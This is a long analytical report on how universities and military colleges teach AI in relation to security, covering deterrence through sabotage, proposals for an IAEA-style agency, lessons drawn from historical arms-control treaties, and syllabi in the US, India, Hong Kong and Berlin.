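*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that if developers made AI projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that full protection is impractical. Building a huge data center underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and insiders could still sabotage it. They also want countries to agree not to fortify data centers, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile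 defenses.

An agreement to limit security at AI companies would be awkward to write, because the companies need good security for other reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend enough security to keep out well-financed terrorists, but not the most capable governments. Few companies would want to leave their most valuable product that exposed, since a spy who can sabotage a model can often steal it too.

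Governments may also struggle to tell when a project has gone too far. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI can take over AI research gradually. Hendrycks and colleagues propose watching for specific dangerous abilities, especially fully autonomous AI research, and using inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from acceptable ones. This helps, but governments may still disagree about how autonomous the research has become, and one that fears falling behind has reason to act early. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off also applies, because a list of the computers a country uses for its most advanced training would reassure a rival but also give it targets to attack.

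Critics also worry that the theory encourages attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that they are describing incentives governments already have, just as people who analyzed MAD were not calling for nuclear war. The comparison is weaker than it looks because MAD succeeds if nobody ever uses the weapons, while their plan recommends better tools for covert sabotage, which governments might well use. A government that discovers such an attack also has to guess whether it was a limited warning or the start of a war.

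They expect the standoff to end eventually. In their view, it would give governments time to build up verification and trade, and several countries could then supervise a slow, careful path to superintelligence and share the benefits. *Against racing to AGI* agrees that mutual deterrence differs from racing, because it slows both sides down. Even a shaky standoff could be safer than an open race, but the standoff would be much safer if inspections came before the first sabotage.

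### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. This agency would inspect projects above a certain level of capability or compute and test whether they met safety standards. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said the next month that he favored the idea but that only member states could create such an agency. Hendrycks and colleagues also treat the IAEA as a model, a middle way between the Baruch Plan and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

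An international AI agency would need an equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material needed to make a bomb. A compute threshold is the obvious candidate, though the agency would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved. The agency would also need the right to search for undeclared sites from the time it was founded. The IAEA, founded in 1957, got its stronger inspection agreement only after 40 years and its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program.

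The larger problem with copying the IAEA is that it mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not build them. The five recognized nuclear powers voluntarily accept some inspections of civilian facilities, but the agency does not count their warheads. An exact copy for AI would inspect countries such as Brazil and Japan but not the most advanced American and Chinese projects. The INF Treaty and New START are better models for those projects, since Washington and Moscow inspected each other under equal rules. Governments could use both approaches, with a US-Chinese treaty for the leading developers and an agency for everyone else.

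The agency would also have less to offer than the IAEA. A country that joins the NPT gives up bombs and can still have nuclear power, but an AI treaty might restrict the same models that a country wants for its economy. Members would expect a good substitute, such as reliable access to approved models, and would worry that suppliers could cut off that access.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

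Artificial intelligence shares some features with nuclear weapons. A few countries are far ahead of the rest, each worries that a rival will gain a decisive lead, and an accident in one country could harm the others. Both technologies also depend on equipment that few suppliers can make. The table lists the main differences.

| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Governments | Mostly private companies |
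| Commercial value | None for bombs | Very high, often for the same models that armies use |
| Copying | Each bomb needs its own nuclear material | Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run a model |
| Visibility | Test explosions are hard to hide | Large data centers are visible, but what they compute is not |
| Demonstrated catastrophe | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | None on that scale |

Private ownership makes an AI treaty harder to carry out. The United States and the Soviet Union owned the missiles they agreed to limit. Congress would have to pass a law to let foreign inspectors into a company's data center, and the company would lobby over it. But employees of private companies can be easier for inspectors to question than weapons scientists, and customers would notice if a company secretly moved most of its chips to a forbidden project.

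AI's commercial value makes restraint more expensive than it was with nuclear weapons. The superpowers saved money by building fewer missiles, while an AI company that stops training gives up future sales. Trained models are easy to copy, so inspectors have to catch a violation before training ends. Training can be hard to detect, but this is less of a problem if a treaty covers only very large training runs.

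AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, and this difference from nuclear weapons may matter most to politicians. The diplomats who discussed the Baruch Plan knew what one bomb had done to Hiroshima. People still disagree about whether advanced AI could do comparable harm, so it is harder to persuade a government to give up a profitable technology. A disaster might change that, but it would not guarantee a treaty, since the Baruch Plan talks were deadlocked less than a year and a half after Hiroshima.

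## Which other historical precedents are used, and how can a comparison be tested?

Courses on technology and security also take precedents from outside nuclear history. In Romania, SNSPA's *Military Technological Innovation, Arms Control and Strategic Stability* covers the machine gun, the submarine, rockets, satellites and drones before nuclear strategy and treaties. The course description never mentions AI, so students would have to make the comparison themselves. MIT OpenCourseWare lists historical sessions on dynamite and stealth aircraft, and Zwetsloot adds readings on cyber operations, biotechnology and general-purpose technologies such as electricity.

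Some of these precedents show how a technology spreads, while others show whether states could agree to restrict one. Electricity, for example, spread almost everywhere, but no government tried to ban it, so we can't use its history to judge whether a limit on AI training would hold.

### How technologies spread

MIT assigns part of a book on terrorism, *Power to the People* (Cronin, 2020), for the comparison with dynamite. The book distinguishes closed innovation, in which a government pays for a weapon and controls who gets it, from open innovation, in which inventors and companies sell to almost anyone. Nuclear weapons are an example of closed innovation, and dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867, is an example of open innovation. Nobel made nitroglycerin safe to carry by soaking it into a porous earth, and miners and railway builders bought large amounts. Revolutionaries wanted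 it too, and in 1880 they set off a dynamite bomb under the dining room of the Russian tsar's Winter Palace. Governments responded by regulating explosives. In 1883, for example, Britain made it a crime to possess them in suspicious circumstances.

In a roundtable on the book at ISSF, a forum for security scholars, one contributor calls AI, drones and 3D printers today's equivalents of dynamite. *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, from the Norwegian defense research institute FFI, also compares dangerous digital technologies to dynamite, rather than to aircraft carriers, the example Horowitz uses for military AI. Both comparisons can be right, because some parts of AI are open to anyone and others are tightly controlled. Few organizations can afford to train a leading model, and a company can cut off a customer who misuses a model on its servers. But nobody can recall a model that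 people have downloaded, so the dynamite comparison fits openly released models best. Even these models, unlike dynamite, need something to act through to do damage, such as a laboratory, a drone or a badly protected network.

The history of the machine gun shows how evidence from one-sided wars can mislead. At Omdurman in 1898, British and Egyptian troops with machine guns, artillery and modern rifles killed more than 10,000 Sudanese soldiers and lost fewer than 50 of their own. European officers could learn little from this about a war in which both sides had machine guns. American forces have used AI to find targets in Iraq and Syria, but success there is weak evidence of how it would perform in a war between great powers, because the enemies there could do much less than China to jam or deceive it.

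Stealth aircraft are one precedent for how long a secret lead can last. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published work in 1962 on how radar waves scatter off edges. In the 1970s, engineers at the American company Lockheed used a translation of it to design an aircraft that radar could barely detect. Their F-117 first flew in 1981, and the U.S. Air Force kept it secret until 1988. The theory was public, so the American lead came from engineering. Similarly, AI researchers have published many of the basic methods, while companies keep the details of training secret.

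MIT also assigns *Conceal or Reveal?*, an article by Brendan Green and Austin Long about managing secret military capabilities in peacetime. A secret weapon can't deter a rival, but revealing it lets the rival start work on a defense. AI hacking tools are an extreme case, because defenders can sometimes cancel the advantage within days by patching the flaw the tools exploit.

In another of MIT's readings for the dynamite session, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald argue that speed, range and precision can win battles, but that a technology revolutionizes war only if it reduces the money or political support that war requires. A knight's equipment cost about £32 in the mid-13th century, while an archer in the early 15th could buy a full set for £1 6s. 8d. At those prices, a ruler could equip 24 archers for the price of one knight. Siena, by contrast, began building expensive fortifications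 in 1553 and had no money left for a relief army when invaders came the next year.

With autonomous weapons, saving money and keeping political support often conflict. A government that wants to avoid casualties and accidents in a small conflict will pay for good sensors and a remote crew, which makes each drone expensive. In a long war between great powers, it needs many drones cheap enough to lose, and it must accept less control over them. Schneider and Macdonald think the United States has bought too many of the expensive kind. The war in Ukraine supports what they and Brose say about the value of cheap drones.

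### How states have held technologies back

The table compares four efforts to limit weapons by treaty.

| Treaty | What it limits | How members check | Notable outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | Size and total tonnage of warships | Reports to one another; no inspectors | Germany, Soviet Union |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making or storing biological weapons | Voluntary reports; complaints to the UN Security Council | Israel |
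| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | The same for chemical weapons, and their use | Declarations and international inspectors | Egypt, North Korea; Israel signed but did not ratify |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Using, making, storing or transferring antipersonnel mines | Annual reports; monitoring by campaign groups | United States, Russia, China, India |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, or 60 percent as much. Japanese planners had wanted 70 percent because they assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be about 50 percent stronger than the defender. By that rule, a 70 percent ratio would have left the American fleet too small to attack safely, at 1.43 times the size of Japan's, while the 60 percent ratio made it large enough, at 1.67 times. If a treaty set a ratio of American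 to Chinese AI chips, the two governments would have the same argument, but without even a rough rule for how much compute is enough.

The Washington Naval Treaty stopped the race in battleships for more than a decade. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that the treaty listed the ships to be scrapped by name, which left little room for dispute. But the signatories competed in cruisers, which it did not limit in number, and the United States and Japan turned unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, which later mattered more than battleships. Observers could count ships in a harbor but not weigh them, and Japan and Italy built cruisers heavier than they reported. A count of AI chips has a similar weakness if inspectors can't check what the chips do.

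Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the treaty's limits ended two years later. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at how past treaties end and found none with specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mostly cover what happens when one member wants to leave. Finke suggests that a limit on AI training last five years, while a new organization works out when larger models would be safe. Members could leave on four months' notice, so that the others could respond if an outsider began to catch up. The fastest builder has needed about four months to build a leading data center.

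The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members and no inspectors. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because officials saw little military value in them, and it did not insist on inspections. The Soviet Union joined and cheated. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) reports that the Soviet Biopreparat program ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed over 50,000 people. In 1979, anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

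Members then negotiated over inspections until the United States rejected a draft in 2001. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) mentions disputes over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls. President Trump promised in September 2025 to help enforce the convention with an AI verification system, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called a meaningful opportunity. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that such a system can't create an inspection regime that members haven't agreed to, though it could help them compare and interpret information.

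The Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members finished destroying about 72,000 metric tons of declared weapons in 2023, handles dual use by sorting chemicals partly by how much civilian use they have. Sarin has almost none, so members can make only tiny amounts. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, but factories also need it to make plastics, so governments allow it. They must declare each plant that makes more than 30 metric tons a year, and inspectors can visit plants that make more than 200. A compute threshold for AI would work similarly.

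Enforcement has been weaker. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and used chemical weapons again. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) reports that the other members suspended some of its rights. Any member can demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of another, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that none has taken place. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, blame states' reluctance to accuse a country that a great power protects. They propose an AI inspectorate modeled on the chemical weapons inspectorate, in which unusual use of compute would trigger an inspection automatically. They also see a staffing problem, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

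A chemist can test a sample for sarin, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nobody has a comparable way to detect that an AI system will cause harm.

The landmine ban began when Canada invited willing governments to negotiate outside the UN talks, where one country could block a deal. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million mines. But in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave because they had come to fear an invasion.

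The Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *From Landmines to Algorithms* (2026) treats the landmine ban as an essential case for AI. The ban is a reasonable model for autonomous weapons, which many armies could buy, but a poor one for AI training. The United States and China stayed out of it, and they have nearly all the leading AI developers, so a training treaty without them would have little to limit.

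A weapon's usefulness in war explains much of this record. CNAS (2022) contrasts the successful ban on blinding lasers with failed limits on submarine warfare and the bombing of cities. Few armies needed to blind people, but a submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant ship gave up its main advantage. Trabucco, who teaches military studies in Copenhagen, gives more credit to institutions and contrasts the Chemical Weapons Convention with the weakly enforced rules on expanding bullets. Both explanations suggest that limits on AI would be difficult, because AI is very useful to armies and no institution yet exists to inspect it.

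### How to test an analogy

Zwetsloot recommends several works on how to reason from history, including *Thinking in Time* (1986), which Richard Neustadt and Ernest May developed from a course they taught at Harvard. Neustadt and May advise officials to write down what is known about a situation, what is unclear and what they presume, and then to list how it resembles and differs from the past case they have in mind. They also recommend asking what new facts would change a presumption.

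The swine flu scare of 1976 shows why. After a soldier at Fort Dix died of a virus that resembled the one from the 1918 pandemic, President Ford ordered vaccine for the whole country. More than 40 million people received it, but the pandemic never came. Russell Alexander, a doctor on the advisory panel, had asked what evidence would justify stockpiling the vaccine without giving it to everyone, but officials never properly answered him.

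Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examines the American decisions of 1965 to escalate in Vietnam and finds that analogies shaped the choice of policy, though skeptics often suspect that leaders choose an analogy to sell a decision they have already made. Officials who thought of Korea saw another communist invasion that they had to resist, but they also remembered that China had entered that war when American troops came too close to its border. This helps explain why President Johnson sent ground troops but avoided the most aggressive options.

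Under Secretary of State George Ball told his colleagues that Vietnam differed from Korea, where the United States had a UN mandate, a stable government to support and an open invasion to repel. Khong finds that officials tended to choose analogies by surface resemblance and to keep them even after someone pointed out the differences.

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018) that some technologies have no good precedent. Lawyers could treat an autonomous weapon as an ordinary weapon, a soldier, a child soldier or an animal used in war. An ordinary weapon doesn't act on its own, so that comparison understates the machine's independence, while the others exaggerate it. All four comparisons also encourage people to imagine a single robot, when the system might be software spread over many machines. Crootof concludes that governments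 need new law to supplement the old.

### The Biological Weapons Convention and a treaty on AI training

People often cite the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that an AI treaty would fail. We can test this claim by applying Neustadt and May's method to a treaty that follows the plan in *The Closing Window* (2026). Under that plan, governments would ban training above a compute threshold, monitor chips, track new ones and restrict research that would make the threshold useless.

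| | Biological weapons in 1972 | AI training in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The same fermenter can make vaccines or weapons | Leading models need thousands of chips; anyone can copy a trained model |
| Unclear | Whether the Soviet Union would comply | How many chips are hidden; how fast algorithms will improve |
| Presumed | These weapons were too impractical to be worth cheating for | The largest training runs are the most dangerous; both governments would rather hold back than race |

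The presumption in the 1972 column turned out to be wrong, so those in the 2026 column deserve the most attention.

The two cases are alike in several ways. Both technologies have great civilian value. A building's exterior doesn't show what people do inside, and inspectors who enter would see trade secrets. A laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample, much as anyone can copy a model. If members of an AI treaty relied on the Security Council to punish cheating, the United States and China could each veto action against themselves, as the Soviet Union could under the BWC.

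AI differs from biological weapons mainly in visibility and value. Many companies make fermenters, but only a few can make advanced AI chips, and large data centers use a lot of power. Daley therefore considers AI training easier to detect than biotechnology but harder to detect than missile silos, which satellites can see. AI also has far more military and commercial value than germ weapons seemed to have in 1972.

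The BWC is therefore good evidence that an AI treaty would need inspections, because governments would have even more reason to cheat. It also suggests companies would oppose inspections to protect their secrets. It is much weaker evidence that inspections can't work, because whether they work depends on how visible the activity is.

This last conclusion could change as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that now takes 10,000 chips five months to train would, within seven years, need only 100 chips for the same five months. A dangerous training run would then be about as hard to find as a secret biological laboratory. Evidence that algorithms are improving more slowly, or that inspectors can reliably find small groups of chips, would make the BWC a worse comparison.

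### Where recent studies disagree

Two groups of researchers at an Uppsala University workshop in April 2026 used the same database of treaties but made different recommendations. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, studied 128 agreements and found that nearly 40 percent have no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues recommend copying the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, whose supporters set a deadline, allowed votes and went ahead without the great powers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues instead designed a large inspectorate, which would be of little use for AI training unless the great powers joined. Both studies count what treaties provide for and not how often members cheat, so neither can show how much oversight improves compliance.

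In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect China to cheat on an AI treaty, as Germany did under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. But they acknowledge that other governments knew about Germany's violations and lacked the will to respond, so Versailles mainly shows the need for enforcement. They also cite chip smuggling as evidence that nobody could enforce an AI treaty, but recommend stricter export controls, which smugglers can also evade.

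James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, considers AI agreements premature and would rather amend existing treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). But the BWC already bans biological weapons no matter how people design them, so an amendment would help only if it added the inspections that members failed to agree on in 2001.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work on dual use Egel assigns, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control in their chapter for Perry World House. They suggest deliberately making military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. In the 1960s, American and Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets had similar launch sites. The armed forces later moved their missiles to remote underground silos, while the space programs kept launching from above ground. Armies could similarly run their AI on separate hardware and networks.

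Daley is more hopeful about verification, partly because he considers only the largest training runs. But he warns that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. AI can find secrets in data that looks harmless, so a government may share less, and its rival may then feel less certain and demand more access. He wants engineers from both sides to test, before negotiations begin, what monitoring devices detect and what they leak. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades.

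## How does the teaching differ in military colleges and outside the United States?

The courses described in earlier sections mostly prepare students to advise a government, usually the American one. Officers in staff and war colleges will have to use AI themselves. Students outside the United States live under rules on AI chips that their own governments mostly didn't write.

### What American officers learn

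The Army's Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, teaches more of the Army's majors and lieutenant colonels than any other school. In spring 2026 it offered a new 48-hour elective called AI Basics. *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* (Hauck, 2026) reports that 130 students took it, from chaplains to intelligence officers. Nearly two thirds had little or no experience using AI in military operations.

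The instructors, Lieutenant Colonels Timothy Williams and Anthony Joyce, opened by asking how many students knew how their rifles work. They then explained how developers build and train a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In the second part of the course, each student built an AI agent to solve a problem in their next unit. Major Andrew Fletcher's unit sends out small teams that collect more and more data, so he built an agent to help analyze and share it.

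Williams calls AI "just another weapon system". The comparison helps officers see AI as understandable, but it misleads them about how AI fails. A soldier knows at once when a rifle jams, but a language model's wrong answers can sound as confident as its right ones. The cause of a mistake is also harder to find than a fault in a rifle, which a soldier can take apart. Even the engineers who train a large model often can't trace its mistakes to their causes. Officers therefore need to learn to check a model's answers as well as to use it. The Patriot crews who fired on friendly forces in 2003 knew how to operate their weapon but trusted it too much.

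Other Army courses are shorter and just as practical. U.S. Army's *Lethality, innovation, and transformation though AI education* describes a three-day module on applying AI that the School of Advanced Military Studies, also at Fort Leavenworth, tried out in July 2025. That November, the staff college tested a wargame that students and instructors had built with AI. Joyce said the work took little more than a week and cost nothing, according to U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*. In February 2026, Army War College faculty taught the Pennsylvania National Guard a two-day course on where AI can responsibly improve planning, operations and staff work, according to Smith (2026) in *AI education enhances workforce productivity*.

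The Navy's schools offer longer training for specialists. Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS Launches New Master's in Artificial Intelligence Focused on Warfighter Needs* announces a one-year degree for officers who will develop, assess and deploy AI. Its first students were due to start in July 2026. The school also teaches a four-course certificate by video for military and civilian staff who need to make good decisions about buying and applying AI (Naval Postgraduate School's *Artificial Intelligence for Military Use Certificate*). The certificate comes closest to teaching officers to judge policy, because a buyer must decide whether a system is worth having.

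At the Naval War College, incoming students attended AI lectures and workshops on July 30, 2026, and faculty attended the next day. Koenig (2026), in *U.S. Naval War College students and faculty discuss uses*, quotes the college's president, Rear Admiral Darryl Walker, who wants military leaders to learn to use AI to "optimize their effectiveness as warfighters".

Joyce wants large numbers of ordinary Army officers to write simple software and teach their subordinates to do the same. His plan resembles Ding's account of how general-purpose technologies spread, except that Ding's account is about ordinary engineers. Joyce thinks an army of a million people could become the world's largest software developer "overnight". In Ding's cases the spread took decades, though AI agents do shorten the training a beginner needs.

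Horowitz's theory of adoption also suggests that a course on building agents prepares officers for only the easy part of adopting AI. An agent that summarizes doctrine costs little and disrupts nobody, so it should spread easily. Armed forces have much more trouble changing who makes decisions, as the British navy found when aircraft threatened the role of its battleships.

### China, arms control and results

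Hauck's account of AI Basics mentions neither China nor arms control, which is understandable for a course on building tools. War colleges also teach about China in regional courses. The Naval War College (2026) elective catalog for 2026–2027 includes "The Taiwan Question", "China and Africa" and a course on South Asian security that covers China. Any of these could include AI, but none has it in the title. An officer could easily study China in one elective and AI in another without studying the two together.

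The catalog also uses symbols to mark courses taught at the Secret level and above. Public documents may therefore understate what officers learn about Chinese military AI, since much of the best information on it is probably classified.

Officers have practical reasons to study arms control too. Military personnel staffed many of the American teams that inspected Soviet sites under the INF Treaty, and an AI treaty would need people who understand both data centers and military secrets. Officers will also supervise software that recommends targets, so they need to know what "appropriate levels of human judgment" could mean when the software produces more targets than anyone can review carefully.

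There is very little evidence on how well these courses work. Joyce says all AI Basics students met the learning objectives, but Hauck reports no test scores and no follow-up. The college is expanding the training anyway. Some early lessons will move into the core course, and Joyce expects the number of students who leave with AI skills to nearly triple next year. The college could run a simple evaluation by asking graduates' units after six months how many of the 130 agents they still use and what mistakes those agents have made.

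Military educators also disagree about how much students should use AI. In April 2025, James Lacey of Marine Corps University argued that colleges should fully embrace it and stop trying to keep students from using it. A reply in War on the Rocks proposed a middle way that protects students' intellectual development. Students in AI Basics learn about AI mainly by using it, so their instructors can't separate what to teach about AI from how much to let students use it as easily as civilian lecturers can.

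American military colleges also teach officers from other countries. Lieutenant Colonel Victor Simukonda of the Zambian army took AI Basics and built an agent that helps soldiers understand doctrine. He told Hauck that partner armies would work together better if they learned to apply AI in similar ways. Learning this way may also make them more dependent on American software and methods, a concern that comes up in civilian courses abroad.

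### An Indian course with American readings

At O.P. Jindal Global University, near Delhi, Pooja Arora teaches undergraduates and master's students about AI and other new technologies. Four of the fifteen weeks in *Markets, Models and Militaries* (Arora, 2026) cover AI, and most of the others cover subjects such as quantum computing, biotechnology, space and nuclear weapons. Students also learn red teaming, or trying to make an AI system fail in order to find its weaknesses. Arora presents the course partly as preparation for jobs that combine technical and strategic knowledge.

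The first week assigns Farrell and Newman on weaponized interdependence and a 1984 article by Jack Levy on the offense-defense balance, both familiar from American courses. The accompanying exercise is set in India. A naval intelligence officer tells Sherlock Holmes, who is staying in Delhi, that someone is cutting communication cables in the Bay of Bengal. Holmes suspects an underwater device that can find and cut cables, and he points out that the damage will harm financial markets as well as the navy.

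The story is a good test of Farrell and Newman's theory, which is about states that control a hub. The attacker in the Bay of Bengal controls no hub and breaks the connection instead. A country at the edge of a network therefore has to worry about sabotage as well as the states at the center, and it could also use sabotage itself.

Arora's week on AI and militaries draws much more on American sources. Two of its six required readings are official US documents: the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Three more are by Americans: Scharre's *Army of None*, Horowitz's 2018 article and the *Superintelligence Strategy* of Hendrycks and colleagues. The sixth is *Superintelligence*, by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was at Oxford when he wrote it. Two of the six are whole books, so students may not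 finish the required reading in a week. Four of the six recommended readings are about Israel's use of AI.

The readings for the week on governance are more varied. Students must read an article on multilateral governance, a United Nations page about its scientific panel on AI, and a chapter by Arora. She also recommends the African Union's AI strategy, which is about development and prosperity, and two guides from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Most of the required reading on military power comes from the United States, while the developing countries' own documents are optional readings on governance.

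A student in Delhi may still read an American text differently from a student in Washington. The AI Action Plan is advice to the American government, but for an Indian official it is evidence of what a powerful supplier intends. Horowitz warns that the United States could lose its military lead if AI spreads quickly. The same argument gives India reason to hope that it can catch up without inventing the technology. The deterrence theory of Hendrycks and colleagues is less encouraging because it depends on countries being able to sabotage each other's AI projects. Indian students could ask whether their country has that ability or would have to rely on the restraint of others.

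### Chip controls from the buyer's side

Nothing on Arora's reading list is mainly about chip controls, though they affect India directly. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped India's purchases of American AI chips, but the Trump administration dropped it.

American students usually consider whether to sell chips, withhold them or negotiate. An Indian memo would start from a different choice: whether to depend on American computing power or pay more for an alternative. Suppose the American option costs 100, the alternative costs 130, and a sudden loss of access would cost another 200. If *p* is the probability of losing access, the expected cost of the American option is

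100 + 200*p*,

which exceeds 130 when *p* is above 15 percent. Each time Washington changes its rules, Indian officials have reason to raise their estimate of *p*. But they may have no alternative at 130, because India doesn't make advanced AI chips. They could download a Chinese model and keep using it whatever Beijing decided, but they would still need chips to run it.

The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology teaches chip policy in *Science, Technology, and Global Security* (2026), a public policy course by Julien de Troullioud de Lanversin that begins with nuclear weapons, missiles, and biological and chemical weapons. Part of one session covers how semiconductors work, which countries make them, and how tensions between the United States and China appear in both countries' policies. De Troullioud de Lanversin describes the two as competing powers that each want to reduce their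 dependence and dominate the industry. The course treats American controls and Chinese subsidies as moves in the same contest, while American courses more often treat the controls as a policy for their own government to design.

The rules affect HKUST itself, because the United States has treated Hong Kong as part of China for export controls since December 2020. An American supplier would need a license to send the university an H200. The syllabus doesn't mention this. Its only assigned materials on semiconductors are two videos, one about the inside of a microchip and the other, by the American outlet Vox, about why China is losing "the microchip war".

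HKUST's session on AI has four readings: an introduction to machine learning from Harvard, a video about neural networks, and two short articles for and against a ban on autonomous weapons. The articles date from 2015 and the other two readings from 2017, so the median lag is ten years, compared with four for MIT's AI sessions. The basic mathematics of neural networks hasn't changed, but the articles on autonomous weapons were written well before the war in Ukraine. HKUST also describes human-level AI as "science fiction" for now. Some of the syllabus seems to come from an earlier version, since it gives deadlines in 2024, and HKUST says it will add more readings.

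De Troullioud de Lanversin does ask students to calculate the energy released by a nuclear explosion, the range of a missile and the course of an epidemic. The two problem sets count for 20 percent of the grade, and both are due by the day of the semiconductor session, so neither is likely to cover chips or AI. A third set could easily include calculating a chip's total processing performance and deciding whether the chip needs a license.

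### Seven theories in Berlin

A seminar at the Free University of Berlin in summer 2021, *The Global Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Schopmans, 2021), used AI to teach IR theory. It began with three weeks on what AI is, its history and its risks. In each of the seven theory weeks that followed, a group of students presented a case and led a discussion of how well that week's theory explained it.

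| Theory | Case | Main reading on the case |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | The US-Chinese "AI arms race" | Report of the US national security commission |
| Neoliberal institutionalism | The Global Partnership on AI, launched by 15 governments in 2020 | An article on whether AI governance should be centralized |
| Liberalism | Surveillance in China and its export | An article in *The Atlantic* |
| Constructivism | A ban on autonomous weapons | A guide for campaigners |
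| Feminism | Who designs and governs AI | A report on gender and race in the AI industry |
| Post-colonial theory | "Global" principles of AI ethics | A survey of ethics guidelines |
| Marxism | The power of large technology companies | A chapter on surveillance capitalism |

Neoliberal institutionalists accept that states live under anarchy but think international institutions can help them cooperate, for example by showing which states are keeping their promises. The last three theories in the table rarely appear in the American AI courses described earlier, and they raise questions those courses can miss.

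Feminist scholars ask who makes decisions and whose safety counts as security. The people who design AI and negotiate about it are mostly men, and Schopmans asks whether international politics would be different if they weren't. Students also read that Poland refused in 2020 to back European Union conclusions on AI and rights, in a dispute over the term "gender equality".

Post-colonial scholars study how colonial rule shaped relations between states and the ideas that people consider universal. Anna Jobin and colleagues surveyed 84 AI ethics guidelines and found that most came from rich countries. Principles such as transparency may appeal to people everywhere, but a small group of countries chose which principles to include. Schopmans asks students how a "Eurocentric" AI might affect the arms race and governance as well as ethics.

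The Marxist week draws on Antonio Gramsci, an Italian communist who argued that a ruling class stays in power partly by persuading others that its interests are theirs too. Later writers have applied this idea to business elites that operate across borders. Students discuss whether such elites could help explain talk of an arms race. A company that wants subsidies or fewer regulations may gain if its government believes the country is racing China.

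The December 2025 decision to sell H200s to China shows what these approaches add to realism, liberalism and constructivism. A Marxist would look at who profits from the sales, starting with Nvidia. A post-colonial scholar would notice that countries such as Malaysia have to live with rules that Washington makes for its contest with China. A feminist might ask who is left out of the word "security", such as people the Chinese police could watch with better AI. Students still need the older theories because none of these questions addresses whether the sales will strengthen the Chinese army.

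A drawback of assigning each theory its own case is that realism looks convincing when applied to a US-Chinese race, and institutionalism when applied to an international institution. Schopmans partly corrects for this by asking how realists would interpret the Global Partnership, and whether realism is a self-fulfilling prophecy. Applying all seven theories to one case would be a stricter test. In the final paper, worth 70 percent of the grade, students must also say what their chosen theory fails to explain.

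The seminar predates the first AI chip controls by more than a year, so it has no week on them. The choice of theories probably reflects Schopmans's own approach more than the German setting, since an instructor in the United States could assign the same list.

Universities in the Netherlands and Russia also teach the subject, but their catalog entries give little detail about how instructors present it. Leiden University's *AI and International Relations* (2025) covers ethics, regulation, and how AI models work, and has students propose ways to use AI on problems in diplomacy. Its content is closer to the American staff college's than to the Berlin seminar's. HSE's *Artificial Intelligence in International Relations* (2026) is a master's research seminar of 36 contact hours, taught in Russian.

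### How far do Western texts dominate?

Research on IR courses in general suggests that the American readings at Jindal are part of an older pattern. *International Relations (IR) Pedagogy, Dialogue and Diversity* (Andrews, 2020), a pilot study, compared the required readings in 12 core graduate syllabi from leading Western universities and four from African ones. The courses dated from 2014 to 2019 and covered IR theory or methods, not AI.

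Nine of the 12 Western syllabi covered only Western approaches. The exceptions were those from Oxford, the London School of Economics and Harvard, and Harvard's gave just one week to gender and race. Of the four African syllabi, one, from the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, was about research methods. The other three spent as much time on critical theories, such as post-colonialism and feminism, as on conventional ones. Even so, American and European authors dominated the African reading lists too.

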